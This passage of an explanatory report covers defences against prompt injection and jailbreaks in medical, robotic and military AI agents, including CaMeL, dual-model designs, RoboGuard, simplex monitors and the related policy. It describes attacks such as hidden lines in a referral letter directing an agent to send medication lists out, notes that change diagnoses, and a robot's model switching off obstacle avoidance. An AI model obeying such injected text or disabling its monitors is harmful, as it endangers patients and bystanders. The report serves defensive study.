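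The agencies describe plants with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, and their local controllers are at level 1. Equipment at levels 2 and 3 supervises a process or a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the agencies, predictive machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't ban language models from the lower levels.

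They are firmer about safety, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Their reason is that the models are unreliable, including in their tendency to invent plausible answers. They list prompt injection separately as a cybersecurity risk, so their judgement would hold even if nobody attacked such a system.

CISA and its partners prefer push-based data transfer, in which the plant sends the AI system the data it needs and gives the system no standing connection into the plant. When data must reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that keeps an audit trail. They also ask operators to build fail-safes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and to include steps for bypassing a failed AI system in their safety procedures. They warn that when AI directly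 influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they advise limiting such control unless a human is in the loop.

The guidance is voluntary and written for owners of critical infrastructure, not makers of insulin pumps or drones. Its reasoning also applies to any machine that can work without a model's commands. It doesn't help when a drone depends on a model's output to fly, or when an operator follows a model's false recommendation and turns the valve himself.

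### A fixed menu of actions

If the model must trigger actions, a developer can limit it to a predefined list. In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of the listed actions and never sees the action's result. A clinic's telephone assistant might be able to book an appointment, cancel one, or connect the caller to a nurse. Because the model never receives letters, web pages or chart entries, nobody can attack it through them.

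The caller can still get the model to choose the wrong item, so the list should contain nothing that would be disastrous at the wrong moment. Utah's list of renewable drugs works this way if ordinary code enforces it. The drawback is that most of the work moves from the model to the people who write the list, who have to foresee every useful action. A request they didn't anticipate will fail.

### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

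A more flexible agent can write its own list for each task, if it does so before reading any outside text. Software then refuses every tool call that is not on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The agent lists two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the address, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

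A fixed plan prevents a control-flow hijack but gives less protection to the details of each action. If the plan lets an assistant search for and move files without specifying which ones, a hidden instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive while still following the plan. The plan should therefore fix the patient, the recipient and the destination as well as the tools.

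Some work doesn't fit a fixed plan. A physician investigating low potassium chooses the next test after seeing the result of the last one, and the PhysicianBench tasks are much like this. An agent that must commit to every step in advance would do badly at them.

### Two models, one of them without tools

A developer can also divide the work between two models. In Willison's dual-model design, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as a clinic's telephone number, software stores it under a name like VAR1. The privileged model can write "call VAR1" without seeing the number, which the software inserts when it makes the call.

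The more freely the quarantined model may answer, the more harm it can do. Suppose a cardiology department has to sort 500 referral letters by urgency. It could run a separate copy of the model on each letter and accept only the answers "urgent", "routine" and "unclear". A malicious instruction in one letter could then cause that letter to be misclassified, but could not affect the other 499. The sender could have achieved the same by exaggerating the patient's symptoms. If the department instead accepts a paragraph about each letter, that paragraph can contain a lie or a new instruction for the next model that reads it.

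### Privileges that fall to those of the least trusted source

The rule that the NCSC endorses, under which a model has only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text, needs no plan in advance. When several parties have contributed text, the model should have only the rights that all of them share. If S is the set of sources in the model's current input and R(s) is the set of actions that source s may take, then

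permitted actions = the intersection of R(s) for every s in S

Suppose a cardiologist may read charts, order tests and send messages, while the outside clinic may only submit letters. Her agent starts with her rights. Once the clinic's letter enters its input, the agent can no longer read charts, order tests or send messages, because the clinic can't. The agent regains her rights only when it restarts with an input that does not contain the letter. Computer scientists have used a similar rule, known as a low-water-mark policy, since the 1970s to keep trusted programs from acting on untrusted files.

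The rule is hard to apply to a patient's chart, which can contain portal messages from the patient and reports from other clinics. An agent that followed the rule strictly would lose most of its rights soon after opening the chart. A hospital could label each entry by author and let the agent read only staff entries while it places orders. A nurse's note of a phone call with a patient would still be a difficult case, because the nurse wrote it but the patient supplied the facts.

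### CaMeL and the tracking of values

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), combines a fixed plan and two models with a record of where each value came from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat it as the fullest form of the two-model design, because the privileged model writes an actual computer program instead of a list of steps. For the cardiologist's request to summarize a letter and file the summary, the program might be:

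```
letter  = read_document("referral letter")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize this letter", letter)
file_note(selected_patient, summary)
```

The system would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the cardiologist's request and writes the program. It never sees the letter.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. Nothing in the letter can add a line.
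3. When the program needs someone to understand the letter, the software gives it to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a value.
4. The software attaches a label, which its designers call a capability, to each value. The label records where the value came from and who may receive it, and the summary inherits the letter's label.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the hospital's policy. A policy might state that nothing from a chart may go to an outside address, and that no recipient's address may come from a letter.

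The last two steps add a protection that a fixed plan lacks. If the cardiologist asks the agent to reply to whatever address the letter gives, the address is a legitimate part of the task. The label shows that an outsider supplied it, so the software can refuse to attach the medication list or ask her first.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks to complete with tools and tries to redirect them with injected text. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved most of the tasks with provable security, but with some loss in completed work. Some loss is hard to avoid because certain tasks, such as "do what this email asks", can't be planned without reading the untrusted text.

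The proof covers only which steps run and where values may go, and it holds only if the policy is written correctly. It doesn't establish that the quarantined model's summary is accurate. Kearns adds that researchers have rarely tested such designs in clinical applications, and AgentDojo's tasks are not clinical.

### The referral letter resolved

A hospital can now let an agent handle the referral letter with the hidden lines. The cardiologist opens the patient's chart and selects the letter, so her click determines which chart the form goes into. A quarantined model reads the letter and fills in the form with the reason for referral, the diagnoses, the current drugs and doses, and any requests from the referring doctor. Ordinary code files the form in the selected chart and marks it as machine-extracted text from an outside clinic, and the program has no step that sends a message.

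The hidden instruction to send the medication list to an outside address then fails. The quarantined model may well follow it and write something strange into the form, but it cannot send messages or access the hospital's own medication list.

The design also handles a legitimate letter that asks someone to repeat the patient's potassium test. The request appears on the form, and the cardiologist orders the test if she agrees. The agent doesn't have to distinguish a colleague's instructions from an attacker's, because it carries out neither.

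Hidden text could still make the model leave a blood thinner off the form or list the wrong dose. Limiting the drug and dose fields to codes and numbers would keep out instructions but not false entries. The cardiologist can check the form against the letter or a pharmacy record, but this brings back some of the work the agent was meant to save.

### Two medical chatbots on paper

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analysed designs for ten applications, two of them medical, without running attacks on them. In both medical applications, the patient is the possible attacker and the medical source is trustworthy, the reverse of the referral letter case.

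One chatbot answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. It must not recommend anything beyond the leaflet or mention competing brands. A user could try to talk it into doing so, and asking the model to cite its sources would not stop her. A better design uses her question only to find the relevant passages, then either displays them unchanged or has the model summarize them without seeing the question. Every statement then comes from the leaflet, although a manipulated search could omit the passage on who must not take the drug. A patient has little reason to manipulate her own search, but the malicious browser extension in the JAMA Network Open study could do so.

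The other chatbot is an intermediary between a patient and a doctor. The model summarizes the patient's symptoms and looks for an answer in a database. If it finds none, it asks a doctor and then explains the diagnosis to the patient. Her original message could distort that explanation and cause the model to attribute false statements to the doctor. The researchers describe three increasingly strict remedies. The software can delete her message before the model writes the explanation, delete the model's summary too, or force the summary into fixed fields with no free text.

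They conclude that fixed fields leave no room for prompt injection in the summary. The entries can still be wrong, because the form accepts "chest pain: no" even if the patient's chest hurts. The form may also have no field for an unusual symptom that would have identified her disease.

### What a redesigned medical application achieved

Kearns measured the effect of separation in a working medical application that writes reports on hospital visits, including the probability that a patient has Covid-19. In the original version, one agent had every tool, and the software assembled its prompts from data that passed through the user's device. The redesign followed TRiSM (Trust, Risk and Security Management), a framework from the research firm Gartner. It divided the work among four agents, gave each a list of permitted tools, enforced in code, assembled the prompts on the server, and screened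 incoming requests for signs of injection.

The tests used invented patients and five small, inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each of 40 hostile texts was tested once on each model in both versions. Half of the texts were in the notes of a hospital visit, and the other half were attached to X-ray records that the system retrieved for comparison.

| Attacker's goal | Original version | Redesign |
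|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through visit notes | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Call a tool without need | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Overall, the success rate fell from 31% to 10% for attacks through retrieved records and from 42% to 25% for attacks through visit notes. The three remaining disclosures revealed prompts, tool lists or processing details, but no patient records. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model was still manipulated into attempting the forbidden call, but the list of permitted tools blocked it.

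Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the diagnosis. Such an attack needs no forbidden tool, because writing a diagnosis is the agent's job. Two notes that imitated a physician's instruction to report a specific probability worked on all five models in both versions.

The redesign also removed a way for users to alter prompts in transit, and it raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. Reports took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, and the cost rose by at most 20% for four of the five models.

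These gains are measured against a weak original agent, which reused a single conversation for every user, so one user's injection could retrieve another patient's report. Kearns tested all the controls together and could attribute only some of the improvement to particular ones. One person scored the attacks, knowing which version had produced each report, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results. Nobody tried attacks adapted to the finished defences.

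Kearns also proposes a remedy for the altered diagnoses. The application uses Covid-Net, an image classifier, to estimate the probability of Covid-19 from an X-ray. In the tested design, the report-writing model received this number and could change it. The application could instead insert the number after the model has finished, then flag any sentence that contradicts it. This use of CaMeL's principle is promising but untested.

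### A zero-trust design still under construction

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a zero-trust design, which trusts no component by default, for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The design has four layers. A sandbox isolates each agent from the rest of the machine it runs on. A separate program stores the passwords and access keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never has them. Network rules let each agent contact only approved services. Labels in the prompt mark outside text as untrusted.

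The measured results concern routine security maintenance. An audit on 11 March 2026 found four serious faults, including 12 access keys in one agent's startup file, and the company fixed all four that day. Six of the nine machines had no faults of medium severity or worse. The sandbox, the key-holding program and the list of approved services for each agent were part of a design that the company was still working towards.

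Maiti claims that the full design directly counters nine of 11 attack patterns from earlier research. This claim is based on reasoning about the design rather than on tests, and the accompanying table supports only eight. The design only partly covers one of the other three patterns. Another is outside its scope, and the third is helpful cooperation between agents, which needs no defence.

The design would make key theft much less likely. But a hijacked agent could still use the keys through the program that holds them, which is a confused deputy problem. The approved services also include GitHub, Slack and Telegram, where an attacker can have an account. EchoLeak extracted data through an approved Microsoft service in much the same way. Maiti calls the prompt labels the most brittle layer because they depend on the model following them.

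The company's auditor is itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this makes it the most valuable target. An ordinary scanning program could look for exposed keys without being vulnerable to prompt injection.

### A simple controller that can take over

A robot or drone can't wait for a clinician to read a form. Since the 1990s, control engineers have dealt with untrustworthy controllers through the simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller that works well but that nobody can prove safe with a simple, much less capable controller that engineers have verified. A monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

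Suppose a language model steers a wheeled robot at v = 2 metres per second. The monitor checks every t = 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the robot by a = 2 metres per second squared. To stop in time, the robot needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres

The simple controller brakes if a distance sensor detects a person within 1.2 metres, plus a margin for error, whether the order to drive on came from an operator, a jailbreak or a mistake. The model must not be able to switch the monitor off. In the Go2 robot dog, the model could disable obstacle avoidance with a function call.

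The architecture needs a safe fallback state. Stopping is safe for most wheeled robots, but a drone with a failing battery can't hover, and a patient whose blood pressure depends on an infusion may die if the pump stops. The monitor is also limited to conditions that engineers can express in measurements. It can keep a robot from hitting someone, but it can't detect that the robot is blocking an emergency exit.

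### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed RoboGuard for dangers that depend on the situation. It checks a robot's plan in four steps:

1. Before the mission, a designer writes safety rules in ordinary language. The researchers used three: respect privacy, harm nobody, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its software maintains a map that lists places, objects and the paths between them.
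3. A separate language model, which never sees the user's words, reads the rules and the map. It turns each rule into a formula for the present surroundings, such as "always not goto(region_2)" if a person is standing in region 2.
4. Ordinary code combines the formulas and tests the plan against them, action by action. If the plan breaks one, the code replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them all.

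In one trial, an attacker told a robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a new formula and blocked the approach.

In simulations with a GPT-4o planner, RoboPAIR's jailbreaks produced unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see the map and RoboGuard's internal state raised the protected rate to 5.2%. On a real Clearpath Jackal robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. The protected robot still completed all ten harmless tasks.

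Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the code will always enforce the formulas, whatever plan the jailbroken model produces. RoboGuard is still only partly a deterministic safeguard, because a language model writes the formulas in the third step. The proof does not cover that step, and the remaining failures came from it. For example, some tests required that model to recognize a hammer as a possible weapon.

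An independent test found much less protection. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of jailbreak on 300 dangerous household instructions in a simulator, again with a GPT-4o planner. The harm occurred in 47.74% of attacks without protection and 23.85% with RoboGuard. The dangers included fire, poisoning and electric shock, which are probably harder to derive from a map than a collision is. RoboGuard also made harmless tasks take 2.77 times as long.

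A simpler guard ranked first overall. It was a version of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a trained classifier, that read only the instruction, before the robot made a plan. Harm still occurred in 20.10% of attacks, but the classifier wrongly blocked only 2.68% of harmless instructions and hardly slowed the robot. RoboSafe, which checks every action just before the robot performs it, cut harm much further, to 5.75%. But it also blocked 91% of harmless instructions, and the robot completed only 11.33% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 64.77% without a guard. AgentSpec, which uses only fixed rules, barely slowed the robot and wrongly blocked 3.36% of harmless instructions, but harm still occurred in 35.55% of attacks.

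### The insulin order

Suppose a patient needs 8 units of insulin, and a hospital's order system rejects any single dose above 20. If a manipulated model orders 80, the system rejects the order. If the model orders 18, the order passes, even though the patient would receive more than twice her dose and could lose consciousness from low blood sugar. An order for 0 units or for the right dose in the wrong patient's chart would also pass.

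A tighter check could reject any dose that differs from the patient's last one by more than 25%. After a dose of 8 units, it would accept 6 to 10 units and reject 18 or 0. But a patient who has just started taking steroids may need a much larger dose, so staff would need a way to override the check. An attacker with several attempts could also raise the dose by 25% each time, from 8 units to 10, 12.5, 15.6 and 19.5, nearly reaching the ceiling in four orders.

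The hospital could instead have the model request a correction dose and let ordinary code calculate the amount from the glucose meter and the patient's stored settings. A hidden instruction could then not change the dose. Kearns proposes a similar design, in which Covid-Net's number would bypass the report writer. A false meter reading could still change the dose, as in the attack that Mitra and colleagues described.

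These designs are therefore better at blocking unauthorized actions than at catching wrong values in permitted ones. Code can check an action against a list of permitted actions, but to check a value it needs an independent source for the correct one. Hospitals often use a model because no such source is available in a convenient form. A record of where each value came from helps when an outsider supplied it without authorization, but it can't reveal an error in a source that the hospital trusts.

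### The drone that has to read signs

The same limit applies to a drone that chooses a roof for an emergency landing, the task in which CHAI's printed signs fooled GPT-4o. A designer could restrict the drone to four actions: land on roof A, land on roof B, hover, or return. A quarantined model would process the camera images and output only "clear" or "occupied" for each roof. A sign could no longer send the drone somewhere else or make it drop its load. But a sign that labels the crowded roof as safe could still make the model output "clear", and the drone would land on people, because both the output and the landing are permitted.

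RoboGuard would not necessarily help. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that it needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures. If the sign causes the people to be left off the map, the code will enforce rules for an empty roof. Giving a guard the camera image may not help either. When Wang and colleagues tried this with two other guards, harm became more frequent on average in every configuration.

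A sensor that doesn't process text would be more useful. A thermal camera could detect people, and a depth sensor could detect debris. A simple controller could then block descent onto a warm or uneven surface, regardless of what is written on the sign. An attacker could try to spoof these sensors too, but a printed sheet would no longer be enough.

This works because the drone can check what is written on the sign with its own sensors. But a machine's sensors may not be able to confirm a sign that warns of mines or contaminated ground. In that case, the designer has to decide in advance what the machine may do if it treats a false sign as true or ignores a true one.

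## Who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable

A drone with a short menu of actions and a thermal camera can still land where an attacker wants it to, only less often. Somebody has to decide whether that is rare enough for the drone to fly. Risk managers call the risk that remains after all safeguards the residual risk. They usually estimate it by multiplying the likelihood of each remaining failure by its severity and adding up the results. If pᵢ is the chance of failure i and sᵢ is its severity, the expected harm is

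p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

This sum doesn't account for whether anyone can undo the damage. A hospital can rebook a hundred appointments that a hijacked agent cancelled, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's HIV result to a stranger. The sum also leaves out the harm of not deploying the system, such as a patient running out of tablets because no doctor had time to renew the prescription.

The likelihood of a failure is hard to estimate when the cause is an attack. Pump motors fail at about the same rate from one year to the next, but attacks can multiply once somebody publishes a working method. A year without incidents is therefore weaker evidence about future attacks than about future motor failures. The official who accepts the risk is also rarely the patient or soldier who would get hurt, so people argue about who should decide as well as how large the risk is.

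### The argument against commanding machines in ordinary language

Some critics would keep language models out of high-stakes work however well they perform in tests. Freestone, in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, builds the case from the nature of language:

1. To communicate is to try to control someone's behaviour without force. In this sense an order, a joke and a line of code are all commands.
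2. People designed programming languages to command machines. Each expression has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell out everything the machine needs.
3. Natural language evolved among people who were partly allies and partly rivals. It relies heavily on context, and people use it to deceive as well as to inform.
4. Armies have made it safer for command with fixed order formats, call signs and the reading back of messages, but misunderstandings still happen.
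5. A language model takes instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it inherits the ambiguity and can also obey anyone who gets words into its input.
6. Models will improve, but natural language won't. Armies should therefore use these models only where mistakes are cheap.

A Pentagon photograph from July 2026 shows the kind of ambiguity he means. The prompt on a Navy officer's screen appeared to ask for help building an agent "to create a WAR". An unnamed official said WAR stood for Weekly Action Report, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot*. A colleague would probably have understood the abbreviation at once.

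Orders given to people can be ambiguous too. Freestone's own examples include the charge of the Light Brigade, in which a vague order led to disaster. But he argues that people have protections that machines lack. They share training and background, so they can often work out what a commander left unsaid, and they can face a court martial. He also thinks that matching the human rate of misunderstanding would not be good enough.

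The reply does weaken the part of the argument about ambiguity, because a model can ask what an officer meant, and Freestone himself recommends that it restate an order in its own words before acting. But prompt injection does not depend on ambiguity. A hidden line that tells an agent to send a medication list to a certain address is clear, and the agent's mistake is to obey someone who has no authority to give it orders. A hostile file could still hijack the agent even if a commander wrote every order in a rigid format.

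Freestone also overstates the contrast with programming languages when he writes that they keep instructions and data absolutely distinct. SQL is a formal language and had its own injection problem, though programmers found a reliable fix. His point about courts martial has a similar weakness, because a hijacked agent is more like a soldier who believes a forged order than one who lies. Still, the threat of punishment gives the soldier a reason to check whether the order is real.

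Freestone would allow summarizing, translation, database queries and office work. He would ban agents from issuing orders, connecting to command systems, operating a user's computer or communicating with each other, and would require a person to approve any action outside the system. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* is more pessimistic, and suggests that these models may never be secure enough for widespread use in the Army. The NCSC similarly advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

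The division into low-stakes and high-stakes tasks is less safe than it looks. Freestone permits summarizing, but a summary of a captured laptop's contents that omits a bridge could send a convoy the wrong way. He acknowledges that only the first-order effects of errors in these tasks are minor. Parts of the paper are also out of date. It treats agents as largely speculative, but Pentagon staff had made 100,000 of them by April 2026.

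### The Pentagon's case for speed

Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on 9 January. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behavior matches what its operators intend.

The department is therefore under instructions to give commanders the latest models within 30 days of public release and to make this a primary criterion when it buys models. Hegseth lists testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The Decoder reports that a later strategy, which would put language models and agents on warships and with Marine units, adopts the same trade-off between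 speed and alignment.

The argument makes sense if falling behind an enemy would lead to more deaths than faulty software would. But the strategy gives no estimate of either death toll, and the balance must differ between an agent that fills in travel forms and one that helps choose targets. Most software faults hurt both sides in a war at random, but a rival can choose when to exploit a system that obeys hostile text. Fielding such a system sooner could therefore help the rival that the department is trying to stay ahead of.

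Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, shows what the department wants to speed up. The strategy says the project covers work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The system does not select or strike targets by itself, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The department also promises rigorous testing and oversight.

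Agent Network belongs at the second degree of exposure in the ranking used here if commanders issue the orders themselves. It would still break several of Freestone's rules, because it is a network of agents built for command decisions. Its inputs probably include material an enemy can influence, as intelligence usually does.

A thorough human check also reduces the project's main benefit, which is speed. A commander who takes an hour to compare an option with independent information loses much of that speed, but if she approves the option in seconds, she is relying on the agents. The department could reduce this conflict by reserving the slow check for irreversible options, such as a strike.

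### Utah's case for access to care

Utah also justifies deployment by need, but its pilot is much narrower. The prescriptions it can renew include blood pressure medication, asthma inhalers, blood thinners and contraceptives, according to Deseret News (2026). Patients take these for years, and a gap in treatment can be dangerous. A statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* describes the aim as a "safe, evidence-based expansion of routine care access".

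A hypothetical example shows why the harm of not deploying a system matters. Suppose patients need 100,000 prescription renewals a year. Without the AI system, 2,000 of these renewals take so long that the patient runs out of the drug while waiting for a doctor, and one in 1,000 of those delays leads to a hospital stay, for a total of two stays. With the system, nobody runs out, but ten renewals are wrong because of errors or manipulation, and one in ten of those leads to a hospital stay, for a total of one. The system is then safer, but if 30 renewals were wrong, it would lead to three stays and be more dangerous than not deploying it. A security test could help estimate the number of wrong renewals, but somebody would have to measure the gaps in treatment separately.

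The Utah Department of Commerce describes the pilot as a temporary waiver of certain rules to let the state gather data. The department requires monthly reports, has reviewers score the risk of each disagreement between the AI and a physician, and can change or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks. These powers make Utah's case stronger than the Pentagon's. The state can withdraw the system within days, and a wrong renewal, which covers at most 90 days' supply, can often be corrected if someone notices it.

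However, the data will mostly describe ordinary patients. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but an outside red-team report "identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". More safe renewals would provide little evidence against those vulnerabilities, because few of the patients will have tried to manipulate the system.

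### The Medical Board's case for stopping

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Their letter gives two kinds of reasons.

The clinical objection is that each prescription renewal is a medical decision that requires someone to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

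The procedural objection is that the board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The members wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals first and suggested that financial motives had overridden this duty.

The letter contains no security objection, although Mindgard had published its attack on Doctronic's public chatbot about seven weeks earlier. Supporters of stricter security testing therefore can't cite the letter as a medical judgment on prompt injection. The state could satisfy the board on both counts without making the system any harder to manipulate.

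The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still checked every renewal. It also objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting. The board only advises the department, so the state makes the final decision. Officials invited board members to review how often physicians agree with the AI and how often it refers cases to them. Those figures are relevant to the clinical objection but are of little use for detecting attacks.

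Public Citizen also supported the call for suspension in May. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

A demand for independent proof of security would go further than the board did, and it would need a realistic standard, because requiring proof that no attack can work is in effect a permanent ban. If outside testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 failed attacks, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Real attempts resemble one another, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts, and an attacker may think of something the testers did not.

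Asking for proof of what a manipulated model could do is more practical. Independent testers could check that ordinary code enforces Utah's drug list and existing doses, then attack the actual renewal system before each reduction in physician review. Even this would make patients wait longer for the system, which is a drawback if it is as useful as its supporters believe.

### What the rules require

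Current rules rarely mention prompt injection, and they assign the work to different people.

| Rules | Must anyone test resistance to prompt injection? | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Not by name. Makers of connected devices must give reasonable assurance of security | The manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not by name. The system must resist inputs designed to make it err, once the duty applies | The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market |
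| Pentagon authorization | It depends on the security controls chosen for each system | The system's owner, with an authorizing official who accepts the remaining risk |
| US defence act for 2026 | The department's policy must cover prompt injection and set testing standards | The Secretary of Defense, with separate duties for contractors |

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 2023 to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, list the software components, and design the device to provide reasonable assurance that it is secure. A company whose device reads letters from outside sources would struggle to give that assurance without testing for hidden instructions, but the section does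 not prescribe such a test.

The FDA decides whether these rules cover generative AI, like other software, based on what the product is meant to do. A language model sold to set insulin doses would be a device, but a general chatbot that answers health questions usually isn't. Software that advises clinicians can also fall outside the definition if, among other conditions, they can check the basis of each recommendation. The rules are less clear for a hospital that connects a general-purpose model to its own charts. Some of the systems most exposed to hostile documents may therefore never go through a federal security review.

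Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, including, where appropriate, attempts that use inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Prompt injection fits that description well. The provider must also test the system against metrics defined in advance, but the Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

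The EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must still meet the more general security requirements of EU device law. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### How the Pentagon authorizes an AI system

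At the Pentagon, the authorizing official is the person who accepts residual risk. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes the process for AI. A system's owner selects security controls from a standard catalogue and records any departures from it in a security plan. The official weighs these departures against test results and the system's mission, then decides whether the system may operate. The owner must track any unmitigated risk from a departure until it is closed.

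Every AI system needs this authorization, but each part of the department sets its own tolerance for risk and decides which of the guide's recommendations are feasible. The guide relies heavily on ATLAS for threats, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organization MITRE. A careful system owner would find prompt injection there.

The January strategy puts pressure on this process. Hegseth wants rapid "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's authorization. That avoids duplicate work, but approval of a model for searching travel rules is poor evidence that the same model is safe when it reads captured files and can send messages. The 30-day target for new models creates a similar problem, because an official's evidence may be about the previous model. INFUSE found that newer models were not consistently safer against injection, so the official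 can't assume that an update is safer.

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, required the US defence department to adopt a security policy for AI by 16 June 2026, 180 days after 18 December 2025. The policy must address "adversarial prompt injection" and "model jailbreaks", set standards for testing and monitoring, and cover staff training. The law does not require a separate injection test for every system or set a pass mark.

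The same section required a report to Congress on gaps in AI security by 31 August 2026. In early August, the report was still due, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive the duty to have this policy because a statute requires it, but the board might be able to waive individual tests that only the policy requires. Lawfare identifies cybersecurity as one safety-related area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, but their agreement on the goal doesn't settle what happens when a test delays a system that a commander wants.

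The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI to follow it. The framework has to cover data poisoning, insider threats and "adversarial tampering", which could include prompt injection, though the section doesn't name it. When the department sets the requirements, it must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

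Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programs, including the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors. The Washington Examiner article reports that the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that certification on 13 July.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order from June, places final responsibility with the people who use the systems. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible at every level. The summary also lists rigorous testing, and contract terms or other measures to stop vendors and adversaries from shutting down, weakening or altering a system in use without the government's agreement. A prompt injection could weaken a system without changing its code, so the contracts would need to cover that case explicitly.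 The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the order's principles to become contract requirements and the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons soon.

### What model developers owe

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that developers have a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful" about the weaponization potential of their models. He was concerned about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find ways to exploit software flaws, and supported letting the government examine such models for 30 days, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). He did not discuss prompt injection. A model could meet his standard because it can't help anyone attack a power grid, yet still follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF.

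Michael has also argued for limits on what developers may decide. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports that in March he objected to a company imposing policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". The January strategy similarly requires the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that in September Michael opposed calls for stronger regulation and distinguished regulating AI before release from holding companies responsible for products that fail.

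Holding someone responsible after a failure works best when someone can trace the cause and compensate the victim. A manipulated summary may leave no trace, and compensation can't undo a military strike. A developer is also hard to blame for a use that its contract did not let it refuse. The developer controls how well the model resists injection and can publish results for adaptive attacks. The hospital or command controls which documents the model reads and which tools it can call, so it is better placed to answer for what a successful attack can do.
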